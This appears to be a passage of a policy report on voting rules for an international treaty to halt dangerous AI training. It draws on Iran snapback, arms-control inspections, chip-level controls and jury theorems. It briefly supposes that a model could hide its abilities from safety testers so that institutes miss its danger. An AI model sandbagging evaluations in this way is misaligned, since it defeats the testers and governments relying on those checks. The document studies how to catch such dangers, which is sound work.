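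Under snapback, a veto could not stop the return of UN sanctions on Iran because the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. A resolution to continue it needed nine votes and no veto. Russia could vote for the resolution but needed eight other members to do the same, and France, Britain or the United States could each veto it.

France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, citing an Iranian stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council presidency, introduced the required resolution to continue sanctions relief. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and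 China proposed extending the nuclear deal by six months and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The resolution to continue the relief fell five votes short, so nobody had to veto it. The reversed default still almost certainly changed the outcome. If all nine governments that voted against relief had been willing to impose sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions.

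The Europeans also used the 30 days to bargain, offering to extend the relief if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on how to resume cooperation, but the agreement contained no deadlines, and the Europeans went ahead.

The three governments probably acted partly because the snapback mechanism would expire in October 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and they would then lose their leverage. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency that month. Russia had also tried to block the trigger through its first draft of the six-month extension, which would have barred the Council from considering the matter during that time, according to Security Council Report. Russia and China dropped the clause after other members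 objected. If an AI treaty gave members a trigger with an end date, they might similarly be tempted to use it early, on weaker evidence.

Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had no standing to use snapback, and Russia added that the Europeans had not first completed the dispute procedure. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative told the Council. In October, Russia, China and Iran wrote to the UN secretary-general that all of Resolution 2231 had ended on October 18, according to Iran Daily's *UNSC president*.

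Snapback is only weak evidence that great powers would accept AI halts that stand unless a vote stops them. In 2015 Russia and China gave up a veto over sanctions on Iran, whereas here the United States and China would have to accept a procedure that could stop their own companies.

### Two ways to approve an inspection

Some arms control treaties let inspectors visit a suspicious site unless a vote stops them, while others require a vote to approve the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council,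 blocking the inspection takes 31 of the other 39 votes, so it goes ahead if nine of those members don't vote.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, which has 96 hours to decide, so 22 members can prevent an inspection by not voting. The United States had wanted a rule closer to the one for chemical weapons, while China wanted inspections to need a large majority in favour, and in 1996 the negotiators settled on 30 votes. Once an inspection has begun, however, it may continue unless a majority of all council members votes to stop it within 72 hours of receiving the inspectors' progress report, which is due within 25 days.

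Neither kind of inspection has taken place. The test ban treaty is not in force, because the United States, China and several other states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation has only held practice inspections, the most recent large one in Jordan in 2014. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

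The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more discouraging for a reversed default, because a government can demand a challenge inspection without allies. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking the convention, and Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, yet neither demanded an inspection. A government may worry that the inspectors will find nothing, that it will have to reveal its intelligence sources, or that the accused state will respond with a demand of its own. A lower threshold removes none of these worries. However, nobody has abused the right to demand an inspection, although critics of such rules often expect abuse.

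### Expert recommendations that stand by default

A technical body might be less reluctant than a government to start a halt, because starting one would be part of its job. In two existing organisations, an expert or official body can make a recommendation that stands unless governments reject it.

At the International Seabed Authority, a commission of experts reviews plans by companies and states to explore or mine the deep seabed. If the commission recommends a plan, the Authority's Council can reject it only with two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each of four chambers. If the Council does not decide within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

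The first chamber consists of four large consumers of the minerals, the second of four large investors in seabed mining, and the third of four large exporters of the same minerals. The fourth consists of the developing countries among the Council's other members. A 2–2 split in a chamber of four is not a majority, so two governments can save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. The Council is not known to have rejected any plan that the commission recommended.

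This reversed default favours mining over caution and dates from 1994, when negotiators were trying to win over industrial countries that feared a majority of developing countries would block their companies. Forethought says such rules are often "hacky and strange" and reflect particular negotiations. An AI treaty could use the same rule to protect an expert recommendation to halt. But the governments that host leading developers would probably ask for a rule that upholds an expert finding that a model is safe unless nearly everyone rejects the finding.

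In 2011, the European Union adopted a reversed majority for fines on euro countries with excessive deficits. A fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. Before the change, governments had been unwilling to punish one another. In 2003, for example, finance ministers declined to take the steps against France and Germany that the Commission had recommended.

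No country has yet paid such a fine. By 2016 Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, and Spain's fine could have exceeded €2 billion, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers let that stand. The reversed majority made it harder for ministers to reject a fine but did not make the Commission propose one. An AI safety institute could come under the same pressure, because governments that found its halts almost impossible to overturn would concentrate on persuading it not to start them.

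The table applies several of these rules to the twelve-member AI council from the earlier examples, again divided into the four members that host leading developers and the other eight. In each case, every member entitled to vote does so.

| Model for the rule | Votes needed to stop a halt | Fewest members who can keep it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 7 of 12 | 6 |
| Snapback, with vetoes for the United States and China | 8 of 12, with no veto | 1, if it is the United States or China |
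| Chemical weapons inspection | 9 of the 10 members other than the sponsor and the host | 2, besides the sponsor |
| Seabed mining plan | 8 of 12, including 3 of the 4 hosts and 5 of the 8 others | 2, if both host leading developers |

Under the snapback rule, either China or the United States could by itself keep the other's training run halted indefinitely. Under the seabed rule, either would need the support of Britain or France. Under a simple majority rule, the country hosting the run would need six other members to vote with it to end the halt, which might be difficult but not hopeless.

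### Chips that stop without a signature

In all these examples, governments still have to carry out the decision. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on controls built into AI chips, describes how the chips could do this instead. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that allowed only computations permitted by agreed rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

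Changing the rules would require digital signatures from every member of a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newly signed version by then. In the simplest version, an approver that wanted a halt could therefore refuse to sign a new version and wait for the current rules to expire. It would not have to persuade anyone else or send inspectors into a data centre.

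The chips could lock too late to stop a run. If a developer had installed a three-month update the day before, the 19-day run in the earlier example would finish more than two months before the chips locked. To stop a run of that length, the rules would have to expire every few days, and a late signature or a network failure could then shut down safe work worldwide.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a rule they call k of n, under which an update needs k votes out of a total of n. They expect major states to reject this and demand approver status. Suppose there are ten votes and an update needs seven. A state with three votes cannot block an update, so the others could pass one that slowed the chips or models it mainly used. They might do this over a political dispute, or to make a leading AI country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that future rules would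 be neutral, so a major state would want enough votes to block them by itself, which amounts to being an approver. A state might still accept k of n if it did not know who would be ahead in AI later, since the rule would also protect it against a dominant rival.

Every approver must sign a new restriction, so the approver most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can become. But if every approver must also sign each renewal, the most cautious one can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

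An approver could use the second power for blackmail, demanding excessive concessions in return for its signature. The danger would be greatest if the approver had secretly learned to get around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and shut down only its rivals. Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let a majority of the approvers, or even just one, extend the existing rules.

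The number of signatures required for an extension makes a large difference. If one is enough, a halt again requires consensus, because every approver must refuse to sign. A single signature would also let a state publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension takes a majority of three approvers, any two can threaten to lock the system unless the third gives in. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which rules they are running, and numbering signatures so that an approver cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the numbering to further research.

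Aarne and Petrie also discuss accepting that any one approver can stop everything, on the ground that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties. This would be more practical if only research chips locked, while the chips that run existing models fell back on a basic set of permitted uses. A hospital could then keep using its AI tools during a halt. But this fallback would be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

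Finke mentions that signatories might hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but plans for a world in which they do not. This is reasonable, because governments would have to trust the chip design, oversee its manufacture and deal with all the powerful chips that lack the controls. A country that can make its own chips could also leave gradually by producing chips without the controls, although the others would have some time to respond.

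### Malicious triggers and repeated halts

A state that can trigger a halt alone could use that power to slow a rival. It could claim to suspect every new model from the leading country, or demand payment not to. It could also manufacture evidence. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place might deliberately cause AI incidents. A government could do the same to justify a new halt.

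If each trigger halted a training run for 14 days, one member could keep it halted for almost a year by using the trigger 26 times. If each member could use the trigger only once a year, the twelve members acting in turn could still halt the run for 168 days. If each halt also needed two sponsors, and sponsoring one used up both members' triggers for the year, the maximum would be 84 days.

A second sponsor would in principle also have to be convinced by the evidence, but most large powers have an ally who would sign anyway. Drafters could require one sponsor from each of the council's two groups, or one state together with the technical body. The technical body would be the better check because it would have seen the test results and would have less to gain from delaying a rival. But requiring its sponsorship would make it harder to start a halt if the body was timid or short of staff.

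Limits on how often a member can call a halt should depend on the evidence as well as the time since its last one. Otherwise, a member that called a halt over a false alarm in January could not call another over a real danger in June. A treaty could forbid a second halt of the same run unless the sponsors had new test results, while still allowing a member to act against a different model. This would also limit how much honest mistakes reduce members' willingness to obey halts.

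Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Executive Council decides that a member has abused the right to request a challenge inspection, it also considers whether that member should pay for the inspection. A similar penalty for abusing halts would probably not deter the United States or China from delaying a rival's most important model, but it might stop a poorer country from acting on a genuine suspicion. A one-year ban on sponsoring halts would affect rich and poor members more equally.

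Automatic expiry is probably the most useful safeguard. Two sponsors could start a halt, but it would lapse after 14 days unless a qualified majority voted to extend it. MIRI's 30-day emergency power works the same way, while the nuclear test ban treaty makes an inspection hard to start but easy to continue. The MIRI pattern suits a dangerous training run better because there may be little evidence and no time to collect votes at first, but members should know more after two weeks of testing. By contrast, the restored sanctions on Iran have no expiry date, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to lift them.

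But a developer or its government can wait for the halt to lapse. A host country could delay access to the model for 13 days and then argue that nobody had found anything. To prevent this, drafters could stop the 14-day clock whenever the host refused a test. Finke similarly warns that under fixed-term agreements, developers who expect the limits to end will spend the time preparing to expand, and that the end date gives lobbyists a date to work toward.

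### Valid halts that major states disregard

Under a reversed default, a halt can be legally valid even if most governments did not support it. The rule is meant to allow this, but a government may then feel little obligation to help enforce the halt, as the year after the snapback shows.

The restored sanctions were supposed to have a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations, but both needed further decisions that Russia and China could block. The two governments rejected the proposed experts in April 2026, and the dispute kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies that year, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council went a year without a panel because appointments required consensus.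 On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported.

The sanctions themselves are still in effect, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), and France said it would study how to enforce them. Britain insists every UN member must comply, while Russia says it will not allow the sanctions to return under any circumstances, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The United States has accused Russia of breaking the sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

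So snapback protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the people meant to monitor them. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem if, before any halt begins, it appoints and funds inspectors and lists the data centres they may enter. The inspectors' terms should continue by default until members agree on replacements.

Opponents who cannot win the vote may also claim that the procedure was not started properly. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran deal, and most of the Council disregarded the attempt because the country was no longer a participant. In 2025 Russia and China challenged the Europeans' standing too. Resolution 2231 did not assign anyone to settle such disputes. In an AI treaty, the head of the technical body could certify within a few hours that the sponsors were eligible, had submitted evidence and had not already used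 their turn. A government determined to keep training might reject the certificate, but it would have a weaker excuse for continuing.

The Seabed Authority's members have also resisted a deadline that a single state could trigger. In 2021 the island state of Nauru invoked a rule that gave the Authority two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining. If it missed the deadline, the Council would have to consider applications anyway and provisionally approve them. The Authority missed the deadline in July 2023, and the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without regulations. Nobody had applied to mine yet, so the members did not have to choose between the rule and their declaration.

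A halt to AI training would be a harder test than either case. Russia could weaken the sanctions on Iran by trading with it, but a government that disregarded an AI halt might be hosting the dangerous run itself. Winning a vote shows that a majority of members supports the halt and may be willing to impose penalties. If only two sponsors have acted, the host cannot tell whether other governments would punish it for continuing. It might still comply for 14 days, because it would lose little by waiting. For a longer halt, the sponsors would need support from other governments, which is another reason to require a vote before the 14 days end.

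## Which mistakes each voting rule makes

Any vote to start or extend a halt needs a threshold. The earlier calculations for consensus and qualified majorities covered only missed halts. If false halts count too, requiring consensus and letting any one member trigger a halt both seem to perform badly, while a threshold near the middle avoids most errors of both kinds. This result depends on assumptions that probably would not hold for real institutes and governments.

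### Nine independent institutes

Suppose nine AI safety institutes test the same training run, and each votes for a halt if its tests find a danger. Each institute has an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous run and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the institutes' errors are independent.

The chance that at least k of n institutes vote for a halt is

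P(halt) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), with j running from k to n

Here p is each institute's chance of flagging the run, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j institutes out of n. Setting p to 0.8 gives the share of dangerous runs that the rule halts, and setting it to 0.1 gives the share of safe runs that it halts. For consensus, only one term remains, so the rule halts 0.8^9, or 13%, of dangerous runs.

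| Votes needed | Similar rule | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any member can trigger a halt | 99.99995% | 61% |
| 2 | Two sponsors | 99.998% | 23% |
| 3 | | 99.97% | 5% |
| 4 | | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | Simple majority | 98% | 0.09% |
| 6 | Two thirds | 91% | 0.006% |
| 7 | Three quarters | 74% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | Consensus | 13% | One in a billion |

Consensus, which requires all nine votes, misses 87% of dangerous runs, although any one institute alone would miss only 20%. Lowering the threshold from nine votes to six catches most of them and adds almost no false halts. Raising it from one vote to three removes more than nine tenths of the false halts and lets through about three more of every 10,000 dangerous runs.

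In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can be more reliable than its members. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) explains that he considered voters who choose between two options and are each more likely than not to be right. The more of them vote, the more likely the majority is to be right, and in a very large group the majority is almost certain to be right.

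If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the "dark side" of the theorem. A model that hid its abilities from testers could put the institutes in this position. If each institute had only a 40% chance of flagging a dangerous run, a five-vote rule would catch 27% of such runs, fewer than a single institute would. A one-vote rule would still catch 99%. A low threshold therefore protects better against weak tests, but it also causes more false halts.

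### The best threshold when the errors have different costs

In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how a group should combine votes from members who are not equally accurate. Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the result in 1997 to cases in which one error is more harmful than the other. If all the institutes are equally accurate, the extended rule simply requires a set number of votes.

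The calculation starts with the odds, before any testing, that a run is dangerous. In the example, each vote for a halt multiplies those odds by 8, because an institute is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous run as a safe one (0.8 ÷ 0.1). Each vote against divides them by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). The body should halt the run if the resulting odds, multiplied by the harm from a missed halt, exceed the harm from a false halt.

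Suppose 1% of the runs under test are dangerous, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and a missed halt does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. The body should halt any run whose odds of being dangerous are higher than 1 to 1,000. With four votes for a halt and five against, the odds are about 1 to 45, so it should halt. With three for and six against, they are about 1 to 1,600, so it should not. The best threshold is therefore four of the nine votes, one short of a majority.

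The best threshold changes surprisingly slowly with the relative harm of the two errors. If they are equally harmful, it is six votes. If a missed halt is 10,000 times as harmful as a false one, it is three. Consensus would be best only if a false halt were about 38,000 times as harmful as a missed one, which hardly anyone who wants a halt treaty believes. Consensus does so badly at avoiding errors that the case for it has to rest on the need to get powerful states to join.

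A single vote is the best threshold only if a missed halt costs more than about two million times as much as a false one. That ratio may be reasonable. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million by the earlier estimate, and two million times that is roughly $135 trillion, somewhat more than the world economy produces in a year. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone would put the cost of a missed halt higher still. However, the ratio depends on the model's estimate that a run flagged by exactly one of the nine institutes has about a one in two million chance of being dangerous, and no real testing programme could support such a precise figure.

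If the institutes differ in accuracy, their votes should count differently. Nitzan and Paroush's rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) proves that this rule is optimal for independent voters. An institute that is right 95% of the time should have about three and a half times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time.

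A majority vote can be more accurate when expertise is spread unevenly among the voters. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury theorems, gives a case with the same average in which two voters are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, so the majority is always right. Two excellent institutes could therefore be more useful than a larger number of mediocre ones, but governments would need records of each institute's accuracy to identify the excellent ones.

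### One institute against the rest

The 61% rate of false halts under a one-vote rule is an example of the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who can each take an action that affects all the others. Even if they all want only the common good, the action will happen too often, because whoever most overestimates its benefits decides. Safeguards against malicious triggers do not remove this problem, since nobody in the example acts in bad faith.

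Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Before calling a halt, an institute that followed it would ask why the other eight had found nothing.

But a developer that starts a dangerous run is also acting alone. If nine developers consider the same dangerous design and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 61%. A treaty that requires approval for large runs deals with this form of the curse, even if a single member can refuse. The developers' version of the curse is more worrying, since a halt is usually easier to undo than an escape.

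*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that people who act without wide consent often do good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A lone institute may also know something the others do not. In the model, all nine see the same run equally well, but an institute in the developer's own country might have tested the AI's inner workings while the others saw only its answers. Eight votes against a halt would then be much weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

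### Members with something to lose or gain

So far every institute has voted on its evidence alone. Suppose two of the nine come from countries that host leading developers, and pressure from their governments cuts each one's chance of supporting a justified halt from 80% to 50%, while the other seven stay at 80%.

Bias in two of the nine institutes does little harm under a five-vote rule without vetoes, which still catches 95% of dangerous runs, compared with 98% without the bias. Even if the two always voted against a halt, the rule would catch 85%. But if each of the two holds a veto, the share falls to about 25%, because a halt then needs both their votes. Both vote to halt in a quarter of dangerous runs, and when they do, at least three of the other seven almost always join them.

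If two members instead always voted to halt a competitor's safe run, the rate of false halts under the five-vote rule would rise from 0.09% to 2.6%, but this is lower than the rate under a three-vote rule with no biased members. A host government might still demand a veto to prevent these false halts, because they would all affect its own companies.

### When the institutes make the same mistake

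Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. Institutes exchange methods, use the same public benchmarks and may depend on the same developer for access. If a dangerous AI system behaves well in a standard test, every institute that relies on that test will miss the danger.

Suppose 10% of dangerous models pass every test the nine institutes use, so no institute flags them. Each institute does slightly better on the rest, so it still catches 80% of dangerous models overall. The five-vote rule now catches 90% instead of 98%. The one-vote rule also catches only 90%, so its chance of missing a dangerous model rises from one in two million to one in ten. Adding institutes that use the same tests would not help, but adding one with a different test might.

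Under consensus, the share of dangerous runs halted rises from 13% to 31%, because institutes that make the same errors disagree less often. If all their errors were the same, every threshold would halt 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. The nine votes would then be no more accurate than one, and the choice of threshold would affect only how much influence each government's interests had.

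*More, better or different?* includes a version of the jury theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 for voters who are not independent. Broadly, a majority can still do better than its average member if the correlation between members' votes is low enough. A treaty could try to keep the correlation low by requiring institutes to design some of their tests separately and to record their findings before comparing them.

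Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses panels of judges who may have been captured, for example by bribery or pressure. On such panels, a unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than one with a dissent. The paper's historical example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rules acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Cancelling a halt because everyone supported it would make no sense, but treaty drafters could count nine identical findings from one test platform as a single finding, and give more weight to seven findings from different tests.

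### Voting against one's own test results

The voting rule might also change how institutes vote. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can change the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen strong evidence of guilt, so the juror has a reason to ignore the doubt and vote to convict too.

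The same reasoning applies to the nine institutes if a halt needs consensus. Suppose they share the same goals, 1% of runs are dangerous, and a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a false one. If every institute reasons as Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, one whose tests found nothing will vote for a halt about 77% of the time. Consensus then catches 65% of dangerous runs, compared with 13% if every institute voted according to its findings, but it also halts 12% of safe runs instead of one in a billion. A four-vote rule, the best under these assumptions, gives the institutes no reason to vote against their findings. It catches 99.7% of dangerous runs and halts 0.8% of safe ones.

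Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory on students in an experiment published in 2000. Groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars they had been given. In one jar, 70% of the balls were red, and in the other, 70% were blue. Each student privately drew one ball and then voted. Some groups needed a unanimous vote to choose one of the answers, the equivalent of a conviction. The theory predicted that students whose ball suggested the other answer would still vote for that one 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. They did so 36% and 48% of the time.

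The students therefore voted strategically, although less than predicted in the larger groups. Unanimity still produced fewer wrong "convictions" than majority voting, which contradicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusion. A few students who vote according to their own evidence are enough to block a unanimous decision, so the theory may overstate the risk of false halts.

Discussion further weakens the case against unanimity. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited communication among jurors or the possibility of a mistrial to the same kind of model. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote against their evidence, and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. A halt treaty could easily let institutes share results before they vote. A mistrial, which leaves the question open for a new trial, is harder to copy because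 training continues if the council deadlocks. The nearest equivalent is a short automatic halt that gives the institutes time for more tests.

In a later experiment, published in 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups of students chat before voting. Simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules produced clearly different results without discussion. Discussion reduced these differences and improved the groups' decisions under all three rules, including in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

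These experiments are a reasonable guide to how institute staff might behave, but a poor guide to how governments would. The students knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, and the experimenters made the students' errors independent. No student had a national industry to protect or an ally to please, and none could stop another from drawing a ball. A government can keep other countries' institutes away from a model, and it may gain from persuading them that a dangerous run is safe. Discussion could then spread that government's misleading evidence as well as everyone else's good evidence.

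### What joint tests show about agreement

To choose between thresholds, drafters would need to know how often institutes flag dangerous models, how often they flag safe ones, and whether they make the same mistakes as each other. Researchers could measure this by preparing 100 models, planting a dangerous behaviour in half of them, and asking each institute to test all 100 without knowing which were which. The institutes would use their own methods and submit sealed verdicts.

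If two institutes each missed 20% of the 50 dangerous models, they would both miss the same two, on average, if their errors were independent, and the same ten if they shared all their errors. A result near two would support relying on a count of votes, while a result near ten would suggest spending the money on new kinds of tests. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, so the study could overstate the institutes' accuracy. It also could not show how governments would vote after seeing the results.

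No published joint test closely resembles this. The nearest is a pilot in late 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American institute's version, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model. If a treaty had set a danger threshold of 80 on a test like this, only the American institute would have flagged the model.

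The three institutes' scores on school mathematics problems also differed by more than five points at first, although the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same worked examples. The teams shared their code and found that the gap came from limits on answer length and from how the software read the answers. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2, close to the American 96.4. This is an encouraging sign that technical disputes can be resolved, but because the teams had shared code, their final scores were not independent. The tests also measured ordinary abilities, so they don't show how often the institutes would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

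The network's second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), compared how well safeguards hold in different languages. The third covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the third exercise was mainly meant to improve methods rather than to judge the models. Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and people from the participating institutes then judged the agents' behaviour. These annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a record showed harm. AI judges disagreed with the human verdicts in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

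For the cybersecurity tests, the British, European and Australian institutes agreed on a common set-up and then each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results much more than any of the settings did. One model solved about two thirds of the tasks on one benchmark and about a tenth on the other. For roughly half of the tasks on the easier benchmark, each of the two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two institutes that each ran such a task once could get different results by chance, even with identical methods.

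The division of work in these exercises would also hide shared errors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten member institutes in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any of the exercises, although Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some work. A fault in a leading institute's scoring tool would have affected every participant that relied on it.

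Recent cooperation may make institutes agree more without making them more accurate. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice, which aims to make evaluations easier to compare, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Common practice should remove accidental differences like those in the pilot, but it could also give institutes the same blind spots. That same month, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. Because the institutes worked together, their finding doesn't show whether they would have reached the same answer separately.

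China is not a member of the network, so these exercises provide no evidence on the disagreement most likely to split a deciding body. Even close allies may not have access to the same models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers because it wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A first study could avoid the problem of unequal access by planting the dangers in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and researchers could invite Chinese institutes to test them too.

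## Whether powerful states would join, comply and stay

An accurate voting rule does little good if the United States or China refuses to join, ignores a halt or leaves the treaty. Many proposals are based on the assumption that such countries would join only if they had a veto or extra votes. The record of other organisations partly supports this, but powerful states have also left treaties in which nobody could outvote them.

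### Voting rules that powerful states have accepted

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. The earlier figures of 45% for majority voting, 35% for unanimity and 20% for weighted votes come from their data. The predicted chance of a unanimity rule was 48 percentage points higher for a security organisation than for an otherwise similar organisation. Blake and Payton had expected this, because governments want the most control where their core interests are at stake.

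It is less clear from the data that powerful states demand extra votes. Having a major power among the founders raised the predicted chance that an organization would use weighted voting by only eight percentage points, whereas being a bank or fund raised it by 76. Banks give large contributors more votes because they need the money. A halt treaty would need American and Chinese compliance just as much, so the two governments could use that to bargain for extra votes.

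Small organisations are also more likely than large ones to choose unanimity. The predicted chance that an organisation would do so was about 50% with five founding members, 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty. MIRI's two-member council is therefore fairly typical in requiring consensus, but a worldwide council that did so would be unusual.

These correlations cannot show what would have happened under another rule. The data include only organisations that governments actually created, so they leave out any negotiation that collapsed over voting. Governments also choose a rule with the likely members in mind, which makes it hard to tell whether members joined because of the rule or had demanded it themselves. And Blake and Payton recorded only the rule each organisation's main body uses for ordinary business, whereas a halt to frontier training would be an extraordinary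 decision.

Written rules can also differ from practice. Gould (2016) suggests that decision by consensus has become more common because democratic governments value being able to strike international bargains in secret. This secrecy is a drawback for a halt treaty, because a government could block a halt without recording a vote against it.

Powerful states sometimes join organisations in which they have no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and other members can outvote them in both. Their membership in the nuclear agency is weak evidence, because it inspects these three countries only at sites they have offered, and only the Security Council, where all three have vetoes, can impose UN sanctions on a violator. The chemical weapons ban is better evidence, since the United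 States and Russia accepted inspections and destroyed their declared stockpiles. But they knew when they joined what they would have to give up, whereas a vote to halt training could impose a large new burden years after they joined.

Powerful states can influence an organisation through its staff as well as through votes. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) model an organisation whose staff can skew their recommendations to suit powerful states. More expert staff do this less, so a large share of the votes is less politically valuable to the leading power. Malis and colleagues conclude that such a state will take part only if the staff's expertise is limited. If they are right, the United States might be less willing to join a technical body good enough to find dangerous models reliably, whatever share of the votes it was offered. But the model assumes that a powerful state wants political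 favours from the organisation, and a government frightened of AI might want accurate advice more.

### The costs of deciding and of being outvoted

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that all the major voting systems are controversial and unsatisfactory, mainly because good rules are hard to design rather than because of how great powers behave. Part of the difficulty is that requiring more votes makes decisions harder to reach but lowers each member's risk of being outvoted. On a council of twelve, a simple majority can impose a decision on up to five members, a two-thirds majority on up to four, and consensus on none.

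According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes expect groups with similar interests to choose lower voting thresholds, because their members have less to fear from one another. A halt treaty would include both countries that host leading developers and countries that host none, so their theory predicts a high threshold.

One proposed solution is quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes for a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. One vote might cost one unit, two votes four units and ten votes 100. In theory, members then buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If ten countries each valued a halt at one unit and the United States valued avoiding it at eight, the halt would pass by ten votes to eight. It would fail if the United States valued avoiding it at twelve.

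Letting governments buy votes measures how strongly they feel, but not whether they are right about the danger. An American government that mistakenly thought a model was safe would buy votes to protect it. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon.

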